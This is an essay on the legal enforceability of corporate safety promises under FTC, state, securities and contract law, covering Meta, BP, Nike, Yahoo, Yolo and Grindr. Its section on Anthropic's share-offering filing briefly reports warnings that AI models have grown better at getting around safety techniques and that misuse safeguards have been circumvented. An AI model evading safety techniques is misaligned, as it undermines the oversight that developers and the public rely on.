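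The same reasoning would help a buyer like the housing association that paid extra for heaters with a promise of testing. It would be harder to apply to a research pledge like the tobacco companies', because members of the public who believed in the pledge gave the companies nothing under its terms, except perhaps by continuing to buy cigarettes.

### What the FTC can collect

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5. It can obtain an order, which usually lasts 20 years, and seek penalties if the company violates it. It obtained the $22.5 million from Google this way, as well as $5 billion in 2019 from Facebook, which it accused of violating a 2012 privacy order.

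For years the FTC also used section 13(b) of the Act to ask federal courts to make companies refund customers or surrender their profits. The Supreme Court unanimously ended this in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). Scott Tucker's payday-lending companies had misled borrowers about the cost of their loans, and a court had ordered about $1.27 billion in restitution and disgorgement. The justices held that section 13(b) authorises injunctions but not awards of money.

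The FTC can still seek refunds under section 19, but in a deception case it normally has to win an order in its own administrative proceedings first, then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The FTC can therefore stop a deceptive safety claim without proving anything about the company's state of mind, but it may have to prove something close to bad faith to get customers their money back.

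These limits give companies a reason to settle, since a first order often costs little up front, while a trial would be expensive and embarrassing. Kelley Drye acknowledges that most of the FTC's privacy cases have ended in settlements. Courts have often reviewed the FTC's rulings on ordinary advertising, as in *Kraft*, but have said much less about company policies and pledges.

Even a company that fights the FTC in court may settle before judgment. The FTC sued the hotel group Wyndham after hackers stole guests' card details, partly because its privacy policy had promised "industry standard practices" for protecting data. A trial judge allowed the deception claim to proceed in 2014. The better-known 2015 appeal concerned only the unfairness claim, and Wyndham settled a few months later. The FTC's settlements are therefore good evidence of what it is willing to allege, but weaker evidence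 of which claims a court would accept against a company with a plausible defence.

### State law: who may sue and for what

Every state has a statute against deceptive business practices. State attorneys general often enforce these laws alongside the FTC. In 2013, for example, Google paid 37 states and the District of Columbia another $17 million over the Safari tracking. Unlike the federal Act, most state laws let consumers sue, though the conditions vary considerably.

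| Law | Who may sue | State of mind | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 5 | The FTC | None | Refunds in limited cases; penalties for violating an existing order |
| California Unfair Competition Law | Public prosecutors; people who lost money or property | None | Restitution; up to $2,500 per violation in a public suit |
| Massachusetts chapter 93A | The Attorney General; injured consumers | None for basic liability | Damages, doubled or trebled if the violation was knowing or wilful; penalties in a public suit |
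| New Mexico Unfair Practices Act | The Attorney General; people who lost money or property | The company knew, or should have known, that the statement was misleading | Damages, up to trebled if wilful; up to $5,000 per wilful violation in a public suit |

California's Unfair Competition Law covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. "Fraudulent" means only that the practice is likely to deceive the public. Until 2004, anyone could sue under the law on the public's behalf without suffering a loss. That year, voters passed Proposition 64, which requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice.

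This is less of an obstacle than it sounds. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court held that people who bought locks labelled "Made in U.S.A." had lost money if they would not have bought them without the false label. *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009) was a class action by smokers who said the industry had deceived them about the dangers of smoking. The court held that only the named plaintiffs had to prove reliance, and that if they had seen a long advertising campaign, they did not have to identify the particular advertisements that misled them. That rule would have helped a smoker like Marie Evans, who remembered a general debate but not the Frank Statement. But the statute lets private plaintiffs recover only what they paid, so it would not have compensated her for cancer.

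### New Mexico's child-safety case against Meta

New Mexico sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in December 2023. The state alleged that Meta had publicly presented its platforms as safe for children despite repeated warnings from its own employees and outside experts, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). The statements at issue were mostly about existing conditions, so the case is closer to one against a company that advertises a safety record than to one against a company that promises future tests.

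Meta's internal documents contradicted its public reassurance. A June 2019 study of inappropriate contact with children on Instagram reported that teenagers made up 26 percent of the accounts the company recommended to "groomers", adults seeking to exploit children. In an October 2020 chat, an employee wrote that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80 percent of prohibited connections between adults and minors. Both documents appear in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), issued after the second phase of the trial.

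Meta argued that it disclosed the risks and worked to remove harmful content. In March 2026 the jury found that the company had made false or misleading statements and engaged in "unconscionable" practices that exploited children's inexperience, according to PBS's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*.

The judge told the jurors to count violations by deciding how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or would have stayed away if it had. They found 37,500 violations of each of two provisions, Quartz reported, and one juror said 37,500 was their estimate of the number of teenagers affected. At the maximum penalty of $5,000 each, the 75,000 violations came to $375 million. The state had asked for about $2 billion, based on 208,000 teenage users a month.

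This method brought back a rough form of reliance. The state did not have to prove individual reliance or identify any misled teenager, but the penalty depended on how many teenagers the jurors thought would have behaved differently. That seems a sensible compromise, although the jurors were plainly estimating.

In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on a separate claim that the platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole community. This claim, unlike the deception claim, required proof that Meta had contributed to public harm. Experts disagreed about whether social media causes mental illness, and the judge preferred the state's experts. He also treated the jury's finding of 75,000 violations as evidence that Meta's conduct was unreasonable, so the deception verdict helped the state win a much broader remedy.

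Meta pointed to its published reports on how often content breaks its rules, but the judge found them insufficient to correct its misrepresentations. Meta's home page did not link directly to the reports, users saw no link when signing up, and a witness explained that the figures measured only the problems Meta's own systems could detect. A company probably cannot correct a prominent but misleading safety claim by publishing accurate statistics that few customers will find.

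Meta also relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court rejected this defence to the nuisance claim because the state was challenging the design of the platforms. It ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for treatment, bringing the total to $942 million.

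The court also ordered warnings, restrictions on chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, as ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reported. The court left automatic playback and endless scrolling alone because Meta's competitors use them too. The order applies only in New Mexico, and Meta has said it will appeal.

### The $25 billion privacy verdict

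A second New Mexico case, which went to another jury in September, involved a promise in the ordinary sense. In 2018 a whistleblower revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Facebook promised a "comprehensive" investigation of outside app developers. Judge Francis Mathew found that the company knew at the time that it could not carry out such an investigation, largely because its records were poor and it had not vetted the developers (Smalley, 2026, *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling*). He called the investigation it did run "willfully ineffective".

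A promise that the speaker knows is impossible to keep would satisfy even the strict rule for promissory fraud. But the jurors also found wilful falsehoods on subjects other than the investigation. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* lists these as data privacy, hate speech and misinformation.

Jurors in the New Mexico case against Meta found 26 of 29 statements misleading and multiplied them by their potential audience in the state, according to Knauth and Novak Jones (2026), in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*. For some statements they counted 2.1 million violations, roughly the entire population of New Mexico. At $5,000 each, the total of 43,899,720 violations would have justified a penalty of more than $219 billion, which the judge cut to $25 billion. Meta had argued for no more than $3.45 billion.

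Meta has said it will appeal. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) reports its lawyer's objection that the jury never found that "any New Mexican heard or saw these statements". This objection looks much stronger against the size of the penalty than against liability. A statement can be likely to mislead even if nobody can prove who read it, but it is odd to count a violation against someone who never used Facebook. Knauth and Novak Jones quote a law professor who considers the count of violations the most vulnerable part of the judgment. Meta could also argue that the penalty violates the constitutional ban on excessive fines.

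Forty-eight other states settled with Meta in August. Smalley puts the Cambridge Analytica part of that settlement at $459 million, less than a fiftieth of the $25 billion the judge awarded New Mexico alone. Until an appeals court rules on that award, it is a poor guide to what companies usually pay for breaking their promises.

### Nike and promises made in public debate

Meta's chief legal officer called the privacy suit an attempt to impose "a tax on speech". The objection matters because companies often describe their safety efforts in political argument, when answering critics or opposing a new law. The First Amendment does not protect false or misleading commercial speech, such as advertising, so a state may penalise even innocent errors in it. Speech about public issues receives much more protection, although *Philip Morris* shows that this does not cover deliberate fraud. Whether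 a statement is commercial speech therefore matters most when the company was careless or sincerely mistaken.

The FTC observes this limit. Its 2016 policy statement on advertising that looks like news or other content covers only commercial speech and cites the factors from the agency's 1988 decision in *R.J. Reynolds*. The tobacco company had paid for an advertisement that looked like an opinion article and argued that a large government study had not shown what people thought it had about smoking and heart disease. An administrative judge dismissed the FTC's complaint because the piece was part of a public debate. The commissioners reinstated the complaint, reasoning that a paid message about the health effects of the company's own product could be commercial, and Reynolds later settled.

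The leading case on companies' statements about their own conduct is *Kasky v. Nike*, which the California Supreme Court decided 4–3 in 2002. From 1996, Nike faced accusations that workers in the Asian factories making its shoes were underpaid and abused. It replied in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors. It said that the workers were protected from physical and sexual abuse, that their pay and hours complied with local law, and that they received free meals and health care.

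Marc Kasky, a California resident, sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law and false advertising law, alleging that these statements were false. He did not claim to have bought anything because of them, and the law did not then require him to. Two lower courts dismissed the case because Nike was taking part in a debate on a public issue.

The California Supreme Court reversed, using a three-part test. The speaker must be engaged in commerce, the intended audience must be actual or potential customers or people likely to influence them, and the content must be factual statements about the speaker's business, products or services, made to promote sales. Nike's letters met the test. Universities were large buyers of its products, and Nike knew from its own operations how the factories treated workers, so it could check the facts before it spoke.

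The majority left full constitutional protection for Nike's opinions on policy, such as its views on globalisation or on how far American companies should answer for conditions in foreign factories. Nike would be strictly liable only for what it said about its own factories.

Justice Chin objected in dissent that this handicapped one side of the argument, because Nike risked liability for careless mistakes about the factories and its critics did not. The objection has some force, and a company might respond by disclosing less. But Nike had far better access to the facts than its critics, and customers had little other way to learn them. Letting Nike be careless about those facts whenever they became controversial would weaken consumer protection on the subjects people care about most.

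The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear the case and then dismissed it in June 2003 without deciding the constitutional question. Justice Breyer, who wanted to decide it, thought the First Amendment probably barred the suit. Nike settled that September by agreeing to pay $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, a group that monitors factories. No court decided whether Nike's statements were true, and the California Supreme Court's ruling binds only courts in that state. Kasky could not bring the same suit today, because Proposition 64 would require him to have lost money or property, but the state Attorney General could.

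Under *Kasky*, a company that publicly answers its critics by saying "we test every model before release" has probably made a commercial statement if customers are part of the intended audience. A promise to start testing next year is less certain to qualify, because the California court was considering claims about existing conditions, though such a promise at least implies that the company now has a plan. If the company makes either statement only in a letter asking legislators not to regulate it, customers are not the audience, and a deception claim would be much harder to win. The same letter would be easier to challenge if the company posted it on its website, where customers can read it.

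## BP and the investors: when a safety statement is definite enough

A safety statement that misleads customers may also mislead people who buy the company's shares. Investors' lawsuits have led to some of the most detailed rulings on how definite such a statement must be, because the judge usually has to assess each of the company's statements separately.

Most of these suits rest on Rule 10b-5, the anti-fraud rule at issue in *Macquarie*. An investor must prove a material misstatement made knowingly or with severe recklessness, reliance on it and a resulting loss. Courts often presume reliance from the share price. Knowledge or recklessness is harder to establish because the complaint must set out facts that strongly suggest it, usually before the investors can demand internal documents. Vague optimism, known as puffery, is not material because courts assume that no reasonable investor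 would buy shares because of it.

### What BP told investors after Texas City

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. A year later oil leaked unnoticed for weeks from a corroded BP pipeline in Alaska, and the company pleaded guilty to criminal negligence. Federal investigators prompted BP to set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The Baker Panel reported in January 2007 that BP's managers had not distinguished occupational safety, such as preventing falls, from process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions. It made ten recommendations and asked BP to report publicly on its progress.

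BP embraced the recommendations, and for three years its executives told investors that process safety was improving. On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig BP was leasing, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and killed eleven workers. By the end of May, BP's securities had lost 48 percent of their value, or more than $91 billion. Public pension funds from New York and Ohio led a suit over 46 alleged misstatements, most of them made before the explosion.

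Judge Keith Ellison of the Southern District of Texas reviewed BP's safety statements in February 2012, in *In re BP p.l.c. Securities Litigation*. BP had asked for dismissal, so Ellison had to assume that the investors' factual allegations were true, and he decided only which statements could be misleading if they were.

| What BP or its executives said | When | Could it be misleading? | Ellison's reason |
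|---|---|---|---|
| BP "aspires to be an industry leader" in safety | February 2007 | No | Too general |
| BP "does not tolerate retaliation" against workers who raise safety concerns | May 2007 | Yes | Workers' alleged experiences directly contradicted it |
| A new management system would bring "a consistently high standard worldwide" | September 2007 | No | BP had not promised identical rules in every country |
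| BP was "making good progress in addressing the recommendations of the Baker Panel" | February 2008 | Yes | The panel's report gave investors a yardstick |
| 2008 was "another year of progress on our number one priority" | March 2009 | No | Nothing to measure the progress against |
| Safe operations "come first whatever cost efficiency measures we undertake" | March 2009 | No | The investors had not shown that cost cuts harmed safety |
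| BP and its contractors could recover about 491,721 barrels of spilled oil a day | June 2009 | Yes | BP was recovering only 15,000 barrels a day seven weeks into the spill |
| The well was leaking about 1,000 barrels a day | April 28, 2010 | Yes | An internal estimate two days earlier was about 5,000 |

The two claims of "progress" differ only in what the progress was measured against. Ellison quoted another court, which had called general progress "too squishy, too untethered to anything measurable". But the Baker Panel had told BP's leaders to match their message on safety with their policies and actions, and BP had chosen to report its progress against the panel's list. Ellison added that a promise can become a statement about the present if a company keeps repeating it. The court in *Philip Morris* reasoned similarly about repeated pledges.

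This was generous to the investors, because many of the panel's recommendations concerned BP's US refineries, and an explosion on an offshore rig is weak evidence that BP had neglected them. The investors' better argument was that BP had claimed progress "across the group". Ellison also relied on how closely the disaster resembled BP's earlier accidents. The resemblance raises a fair suspicion, but relying on it comes close to judging the statements by hindsight.

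Ellison was not always consistent in separating vague statements from actionable ones. BP had said that it would "document and rigorously follow procedures for safe and effective operating". He listed that statement among the vague ones in one footnote and called it actionable in another.

### Forecasts and what executives knew

BP also invoked a 1995 statute that protects forward-looking statements, including management's plans for future operations. The protection applies if the company attaches meaningful warnings to the statement, or if the investors cannot prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. Proving recklessness is not enough. BP claimed this protection for eight statements, but Ellison never had to decide whether it applied. He had already rejected six of them on other grounds, and the surviving parts of the other two were not the parts BP called forecasts.

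The court dismissed the claim based on one of the few real promises in the case, along with the claims based on slogans. In February 2007 Tony Hayward, who became chief executive that May, told analysts that BP would "in some cases deliberately slow the pace of our activity" to improve safety. The words "in some cases" made it very hard to say when BP had broken that promise.

A definite false statement was not enough unless the speaker knew it was false. Robert Malone, the head of BP America, made the denial about retaliation in testimony to Congress in May 2007. The investors alleged that BP's ombudsman told him about retaliation in 2008, after he had testified, so Ellison dismissed the claims against Malone.

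Hayward could less easily claim ignorance. He had promised to focus on safety "like a laser", taken a company course on process safety, and once complained of being bored with repeating "safety, people, and performance". Ellison thought that an executive who had made safety reform his personal project either knew how it was going or was reckless not to find out. That reasoning makes it risky for a chief executive to publicly champion a safety programme without checking on it.

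### How the BP case ended

The investors never got a trial on BP's safety statements. *In re BP P.L.C. Securities Litigation* (Ellison, 2013) dismissed part of an amended complaint but let the case continue. The investors then asked to sue as a class, arguing that BP had hidden how likely a disaster was and that they should therefore recover their losses from the fall in the share price when the disaster came.

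A 2014 order from the Southern District of Texas sets out the objection that this would overcompensate investors. Suppose BP's statements had led the market to put the chance of a $91 billion disaster at 1 percent when it was really 3 percent. Telling the truth would have lowered BP's value by about 2 percent of $91 billion, or $1.8 billion. Investors together would have overpaid by roughly that amount, but they were asking for much closer to the whole $91 billion.

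Recovering the full drop in share price makes sense only for an investor who would not have bought the shares if they had known the true risk. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, held in September 2015 that a court would have to ask each investor about this separately, according to Simpson Thacher's *Circuit Court Decisions Addressing Loss Causation and Damages* (2015). A class action could not do that. In May 2016, the Supreme Court declined to review the decision, as Mealey's (2016) reported. The ruling is a serious obstacle to suits over any rare catastrophe, because the company will usually have misstated the odds of the catastrophe, while most of the loss comes from the catastrophe itself.

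People who bought after the explosion had a simpler claim, because BP had allegedly given them a false figure for the size of a leak that was already happening. The courts let them sue as a class. BP's *Deepwater Horizon* (2016), a press release, announced a $175 million settlement with them, about 0.2 percent of the $91 billion. BP had already agreed in 2012 to pay $525 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. The SEC's *Complaint* (2012) also concerned the size of the leak, as reported in three filings BP made after the explosion. The class action ended without any finding on whether BP's earlier claims about process safety were fraudulent.

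The class settlement did not compensate the explosion's physical victims, whose claims for injury, death and property damage went to a separate proceeding in Louisiana. An investor suit repays people who paid too much for a share, so it does nothing for a rig worker who believed BP's assurances or a shareholder who bought years earlier and kept the shares. Because the company pays, its current shareholders bear much of the cost.

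### Codes of conduct

Appeals courts have been stricter with investors who sue over ethics codes. Hewlett-Packard strengthened its code of conduct after a 2006 scandal in which its investigators obtained directors' and journalists' phone records by deception. Its chief executive, Mark Hurd, promoted the new code, then resigned in 2010 after the company concluded that he had broken it, partly by submitting inaccurate expense reports. The share price fell and investors sued. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), the Ninth Circuit held that the code was "inherently aspirational", meaning that it expressed how the company wanted people to behave and did not imply that everyone was doing so.

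The court worried that every breach of a code would otherwise become securities fraud. It also noted that federal rules effectively require public companies to adopt an ethics code. That second reason is much weaker for a voluntary safety promise, which no regulator required.

In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), investors sued a health insurer that federal officials had temporarily barred from enrolling new Medicare patients because of widespread compliance failures. The Second Circuit called the statements about integrity in Cigna's code of ethics "a textbook example of puffery". The investors also relied on a more concrete statement in an annual report that Cigna had established policies and procedures to comply with the rules. The court rejected that claim too, because Cigna had surrounded the statement with warnings about how complicated and uncertain the rules were.

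The same court had reached a different result in *Meyer v. Jinkosolar* (2014). JinkoSolar, a Chinese solar-panel maker, had told investors that its factories had pollution-control equipment and environmental teams on duty 24 hours a day. The equipment and teams existed, but the court held that the description could still mislead if they were failing to prevent serious pollution at the time, because investors would infer from such detail that the measures were reasonably effective. JinkoSolar had described what its safeguards were and when they operated, whereas Cigna had said only that it had procedures.

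### A working test

These rulings suggest that a safety statement is more likely to support a claim if it gives a date or a number, describes something the company has already done, and can be checked against records or an outside standard. Words like "committed to" and "strive" make liability less likely. For example, a court could not test a heater manufacturer's statement that it is "committed to every family's safety." If the manufacturer says instead that a laboratory tested 400 of its heaters in June and found no leaks, an investor can ask for the laboratory's report.

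The surrounding words can make a vague phrase definite enough to support a claim. In November 2007 Hayward said BP was "absolutely committed" to becoming a world leader in process safety, which would normally be puffery. Ellison let the investors pursue the statement because Hayward had also said that BP was implementing the Baker Panel's roadmap.

The puffery rule's weakness is that it lets judges decide what investors care about, often without evidence. BP's executives repeatedly told analysts that safety was their first priority, presumably to reassure them. The rule seems right for a single slogan, since otherwise any accident at a company that had praised its own safety could lead to a fraud suit. But it is harder to defend for a campaign that ran for three years after a fatal explosion.

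### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, is a useful test because companies face stricter rules when they first sell shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had confidentially sent the SEC a draft registration statement, the document a company must file before such a sale. It made the filing public on October 26.

Anthropic devoted about 90 of the roughly 300 pages in its SEC filing to risks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It told investors that people inside and outside the company feared that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warned that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors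 include human extinction*, 2026).

The filing is more guarded about what Anthropic will do to prevent such harm. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the company would accept outside evaluators working inside it, but would take other measures to slow the most advanced AI development only if the whole industry did. He also read the filing as claiming that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it could not use AI to build better AI. Investors therefore have some notice that competition could limit the company's safety commitments, and Anthropic had revised its safety policy repeatedly since 2023. According to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, the company warned that shareholders may find it difficult to replace its directors, so they would have little power to enforce those commitments by voting.

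Most of this is warning rather than promise, so the definiteness test applies to little of it. One exception is Anthropic's statement that it has deployed safeguards to detect and block misuse of its models. That statement describes a completed act, and as in *Jinkosolar*, investors might take it to mean the safeguards work reasonably well. But Anthropic added that the safeguards are incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

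The words "have been" matter because investors may be able to sue over a warning that describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In a 2023 ruling, the Ninth Circuit let investors sue Facebook over a warning that outsiders might misuse its users' data, because the company allegedly knew that Cambridge Analytica had already done so. Anthropic warns that its ability to measure alignment, meaning how well its models act as intended, "may decline." That wording is more open to the same challenge, because it could be misleading if the ability had already declined by the time of the sale.

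### Why a first share sale is riskier for the company

Buyers in a public offering can sue under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which is much easier to satisfy than Rule 10b-5. It applies if the registration statement, when it took effect, contained a material untrue statement or left out a material fact that the law required or that investors needed to avoid being misled. Buyers do not have to prove that anyone knew about the misstatement or omission, and they generally do not have to prove that they relied on it. Directors and the banks selling the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company cannot.

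Under that rule, Malone's ignorance would not have protected BP. If BP had denied retaliation in a registration statement and the denial was materially false, buyers could have sued the company without showing what any executive knew. The same would be true if an AI company wrote that it had completed a safety test that its staff had quietly skipped.

Section 11 would also reduce the problem that defeated BP's earlier investors. Its damages formula starts from the price the investor paid, capped at the offering price, and the company must prove that something other than the misstatement caused the shares to fall. After an AI disaster, the company could still argue that the disaster caused most of the loss, but it would have to prove that.

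Congress also excluded initial public offerings from the statutory protection for forecasts, which BP had invoked, probably because a company new to the market has no track record to help investors judge its forecasts. Courts can still dismiss a claim under an older, judge-made doctrine called "bespeaks caution" if specific warnings would have kept a forecast from misleading a reasonable investor. Anthropic's long list of risks could help it under that doctrine.

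The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not untrue merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it reached the opinion. "We believe our safeguards are effective" could therefore be misleading if the company had never tested them.

Liability under Section 11 depends only on whether the registration statement was accurate when it took effect. A company that describes its safety policy truthfully and weakens it a year later has not violated Section 11, though it could face a Rule 10b-5 suit if it keeps describing the old policy to investors.

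Anthropic's offering had not gone ahead as of October 28, 2026. Mowshowitz noted that the filing had no share price and expected the company to add one in an amendment, along with its latest quarterly results. Anthropic could also rewrite its safety statements before the registration statement took effect, and buyers could bring a section 11 claim only over the final version.

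## Yolo and Yahoo: safety promises made directly to users

A company can identify the users of its app more easily than the readers of a newspaper advertisement. It has their accounts, can send them notices, and usually has a written agreement with them. Contract law and promissory estoppel therefore fit a safety promise made to users better than one made to the public. The leading cases concern online platforms, which have an extra defence under section 230, the law on users' posts that Meta invoked in New Mexico.

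### When a promise becomes enforceable

A contract normally requires an offer, an acceptance and consideration, meaning that each side gives something in exchange for what the other gives or promises. The parties must also intend to be bound, which courts judge by their words and actions, not their private thoughts.

Promissory estoppel can take the place of consideration. Judge O'Scannlain (2009), in *Barnes v. Yahoo!, Inc*, set out four requirements under Oregon law:

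- the defendant made a promise;
- a reasonable person in the defendant's position could foresee that it would lead to the kind of conduct that followed;
- the plaintiff actually relied on it;
- the plaintiff's position changed substantially as a result.

Most states also require the promise to be as clear as one that could serve as an offer. Estoppel helps someone who gave nothing in return for a promise, but not someone who received only a vague assurance. Some courts award the value of what the defendant promised, while others award only what the plaintiff lost by relying on it.

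An announcement to the public usually fails under both rules. In the Frank Statement, the cigarette makers did not ask smokers to do anything in exchange for research, so smokers had no offer to accept and made no bargain. The companies also could not foresee reliance by any particular person. A smoker suing in estoppel would have to prove that the pledge was definite and that it led the smoker to keep smoking.

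A public announcement can still create a contract if it asks for something specific in return, though few companies word their safety pledges that way. In the English case *Carlill v. Carbolic Smoke Ball Co.* (1893), a company advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its inhaler as directed for two weeks, and said it had deposited £1,000 in a bank to show its sincerity. Elizabeth Carlill bought the inhaler, used it and caught influenza, and the court made the company pay.

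### A telephone call from Yahoo

After Cecilia Barnes ended a relationship in late 2004, her former boyfriend posted fake Yahoo profiles of her that included nude photographs and her work contact details. Strangers began to call and visit her office expecting sex. Barnes sent Yahoo a copy of her identification and a signed request to remove the profiles, as its policy required. She wrote several more times over the next two months and got no reply.

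The day before a local news programme planned to cover the story, Yahoo's director of communications phoned Barnes. The director said that she would "personally walk the statements over" to the responsible division, which would "take care of it". About two months later the profiles were still up, and Barnes sued. Yahoo then removed them.

Barnes sued for negligent undertaking under section 323, the rule under which the smoker in *Evans* lost, and the court read her complaint as also raising promissory estoppel. Yahoo relied on section 230, which forbids courts to treat a platform as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Congress passed section 230 in 1996, after a New York court had given companies a reason not to moderate at all. The court had held that an internet service could be liable as the publisher of a user's libel because the service had removed some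 other offensive messages.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided whether section 230 barred each claim by looking at where Yahoo's alleged duty came from. The negligence claim was that Yahoo had carelessly failed to remove the profiles. Deciding what to remove is a publisher's job, so section 230 barred that claim. Section 230 did not apply to the estoppel claim because the alleged duty came from Yahoo's promise.

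The distinction between the two claims is weak, because Yahoo's conduct was the same in both. The court's better argument was that section 230 sets a default rule for dealings between strangers, and that a company that makes an enforceable promise has agreed to depart from it. The result is still odd, because an injured person without a contract would ordinarily sue for negligence. Section 230 may bar that claim against a platform, leaving only a claim that requires a clear promise.

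Judge O'Scannlain also wrote that to undertake something, within the meaning of the tort, "is to do it". His reading supports the courts that think a bare promise is not an undertaking. However, he was interpreting section 230 and did not decide whether Barnes had a valid negligence claim under Oregon law.

Yahoo then argued that Barnes had not relied on the call. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Barnes v. Yahoo! Opinion on Remand a Caution to Web Site Operators* (2009), she had told the reporter that the profiles were coming down, in effect calling off the story. The trial court inferred that Yahoo had wanted her to do this. It found it harder to decide whether she had changed her position, but accepted that the profiles might have stayed up longer because Yahoo no longer feared bad publicity. Proskauer thought such facts unlikely to recur. A user who only stopped complaining after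 a similar call would have a weaker case.

### Yolo's warning to bullies

Yolo Technologies made an add-on for Snapchat that let teenagers post questions and receive anonymous answers. It had about ten million users and no more than ten staff. It told users, "If you send harassing messages to our users, your identity will be revealed", and said it would ban people for inappropriate use.

Three children and the estate of a fourth, Carson Bride, alleged that Yolo never did either. Carson received a stream of humiliating messages and searched the internet for a way to find out who was sending them. He died by suicide in June 2020. Another child, who received death threats, asked Yolo to unmask the senders and got no response. Carson's mother emailed the address Yolo gave for law enforcement, but the message bounced.

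In *The Estate of Carson Bride v. Yolo Technologies, Inc*, Judge Siler (2024) held that section 230 barred the product liability claims. The families had argued that an anonymous app for teenagers was defective and that Yolo should have warned of the danger. The court reasoned that the harm came from other users' messages, so these claims amounted to blaming Yolo for not moderating those messages. It also refused to treat anonymity as unreasonably dangerous in itself.

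The claims for intentional and negligent misrepresentation survived because they were based on what Yolo had told its users. The court wrote that Section 230 "does not immunize them from breaking their promises".

The Ninth Circuit extended *Barnes* beyond contract law by applying it to misrepresentation, which is a tort. The extension makes sense, because the court has long said that the name of a claim does not matter under section 230. But the court also said that a platform is immune if moderating content is the only way to fulfil the duty. Read literally, that rule would have barred Barnes's own claim, because Yahoo could keep its promise only by removing the profiles. The court plainly did not mean to overrule *Barnes*, so the rule probably applies only to duties that do not come from a promise.

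Other courts may not follow this approach. *When It Comes to Section 230* (2024) reports that California's state courts have repeatedly applied section 230 to contract claims. It appeared on the blog of law professor Eric Goldman, who criticises the Ninth Circuit's rulings there.

*Barnes* and *Yolo* decided only that section 230 did not bar these claims at the outset. They left open whether the promises were enforceable. The plaintiffs still had to prove their claims, and in *Yolo* they lost even though the company stopped defending the case, which often lets a plaintiff win by default. Judge Fred Slaughter refused a default judgment in March 2026, then refused again in May and dismissed the case, according to *The YOLO Remand Shows Why the 9th Circuit Should Stop Carving Up* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog. He also declined to let the families try a third time, according to Bloomberg Law's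 *Anonymous Messaging App Escapes Deceptive Ad Suit Over Bullying* (2026).

Slaughter thought Yolo was threatening bullies, whom it addressed as "you", and promised their victims nothing. He also found terms such as "harassing messages" and "inappropriate usage" too subjective to enforce, and did not think the families were justified in relying on Yolo's statements.

The audience objection seems weak. A school that tells every pupil it will expel bullies also reassures the pupils who fear them, and Yolo showed its notices to all new users. The vagueness objection is stronger, especially against a class action, because a court would have to judge millions of messages one by one. But a death threat is harassment under any definition, and the families alleged that Yolo had never unmasked anyone.

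### Grindr's "safe and secure environment"

In 2019 a 15-year-old boy in Canada signed up for Grindr, a dating app for gay and bisexual men, by stating that he was over 18, which Grindr did not check. Over four days the app matched him with four men, each of whom, he alleged, raped him. Three of the men later received criminal sentences. One of his claims against Grindr was that it had negligently misrepresented the app as "designed to create a safe and secure environment for its users".

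In *Doe v. Grindr Inc*, Judge Ikuta (2025) rejected that claim for two reasons. The statement described Grindr's moderation policy rather than making a specific promise, so section 230 barred the claim. The statement was also "too general to be enforced", which is close to calling it puffery.

The second reason would apply equally to a heater manufacturer, which has no users' posts to moderate and so cannot use section 230. The first is less convincing because Grindr made the statement itself, and a reader could take it as a claim about how the company had built the app, including whether the app kept children out.

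### Four promises from one dating app

Suppose a woman reports to a dating app that a man she met through it is threatening her. The company does nothing, and he attacks her. Her chances of winning a contract or estoppel claim against the company depend heavily on what it had told her.

| What the company said | Where | Likely result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your safety comes first" | Advertisement | She loses | Too general, like Grindr's assurance |
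| "Harass anyone and you'll be banned" | Notice to all new users | She probably loses | A court may read it as a warning to harassers, as in *Yolo* |
| "If you report a threat, our staff will reply within 24 hours" | Terms of service | She has a good contract argument, unless a disclaimer defeats it | It addresses the person at risk and sets a deadline |
| "I'll close his account tonight" | Call from the safety manager | She has a good estoppel argument if she relied on it | It resembles Yahoo's call to Barnes |

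The manager's assurance is the easiest to enforce, but it protects only one person. The 24-hour promise covers every user, so enforcing it would do far more for safety.

Contract law has an advantage here because the woman would not have to prove that she read and relied on the promise. That requirement can defeat a misrepresentation claim. In *Bogard v. TikTok*, the court thought that promises to remove content might be actionable, but the plaintiffs had not alleged relying on those promises, according to *District Court Again Rejects Plaintiffs' Attempts to Manufacture Common Law Notice-and-Takedown Duties*, on Eric Goldman's blog.

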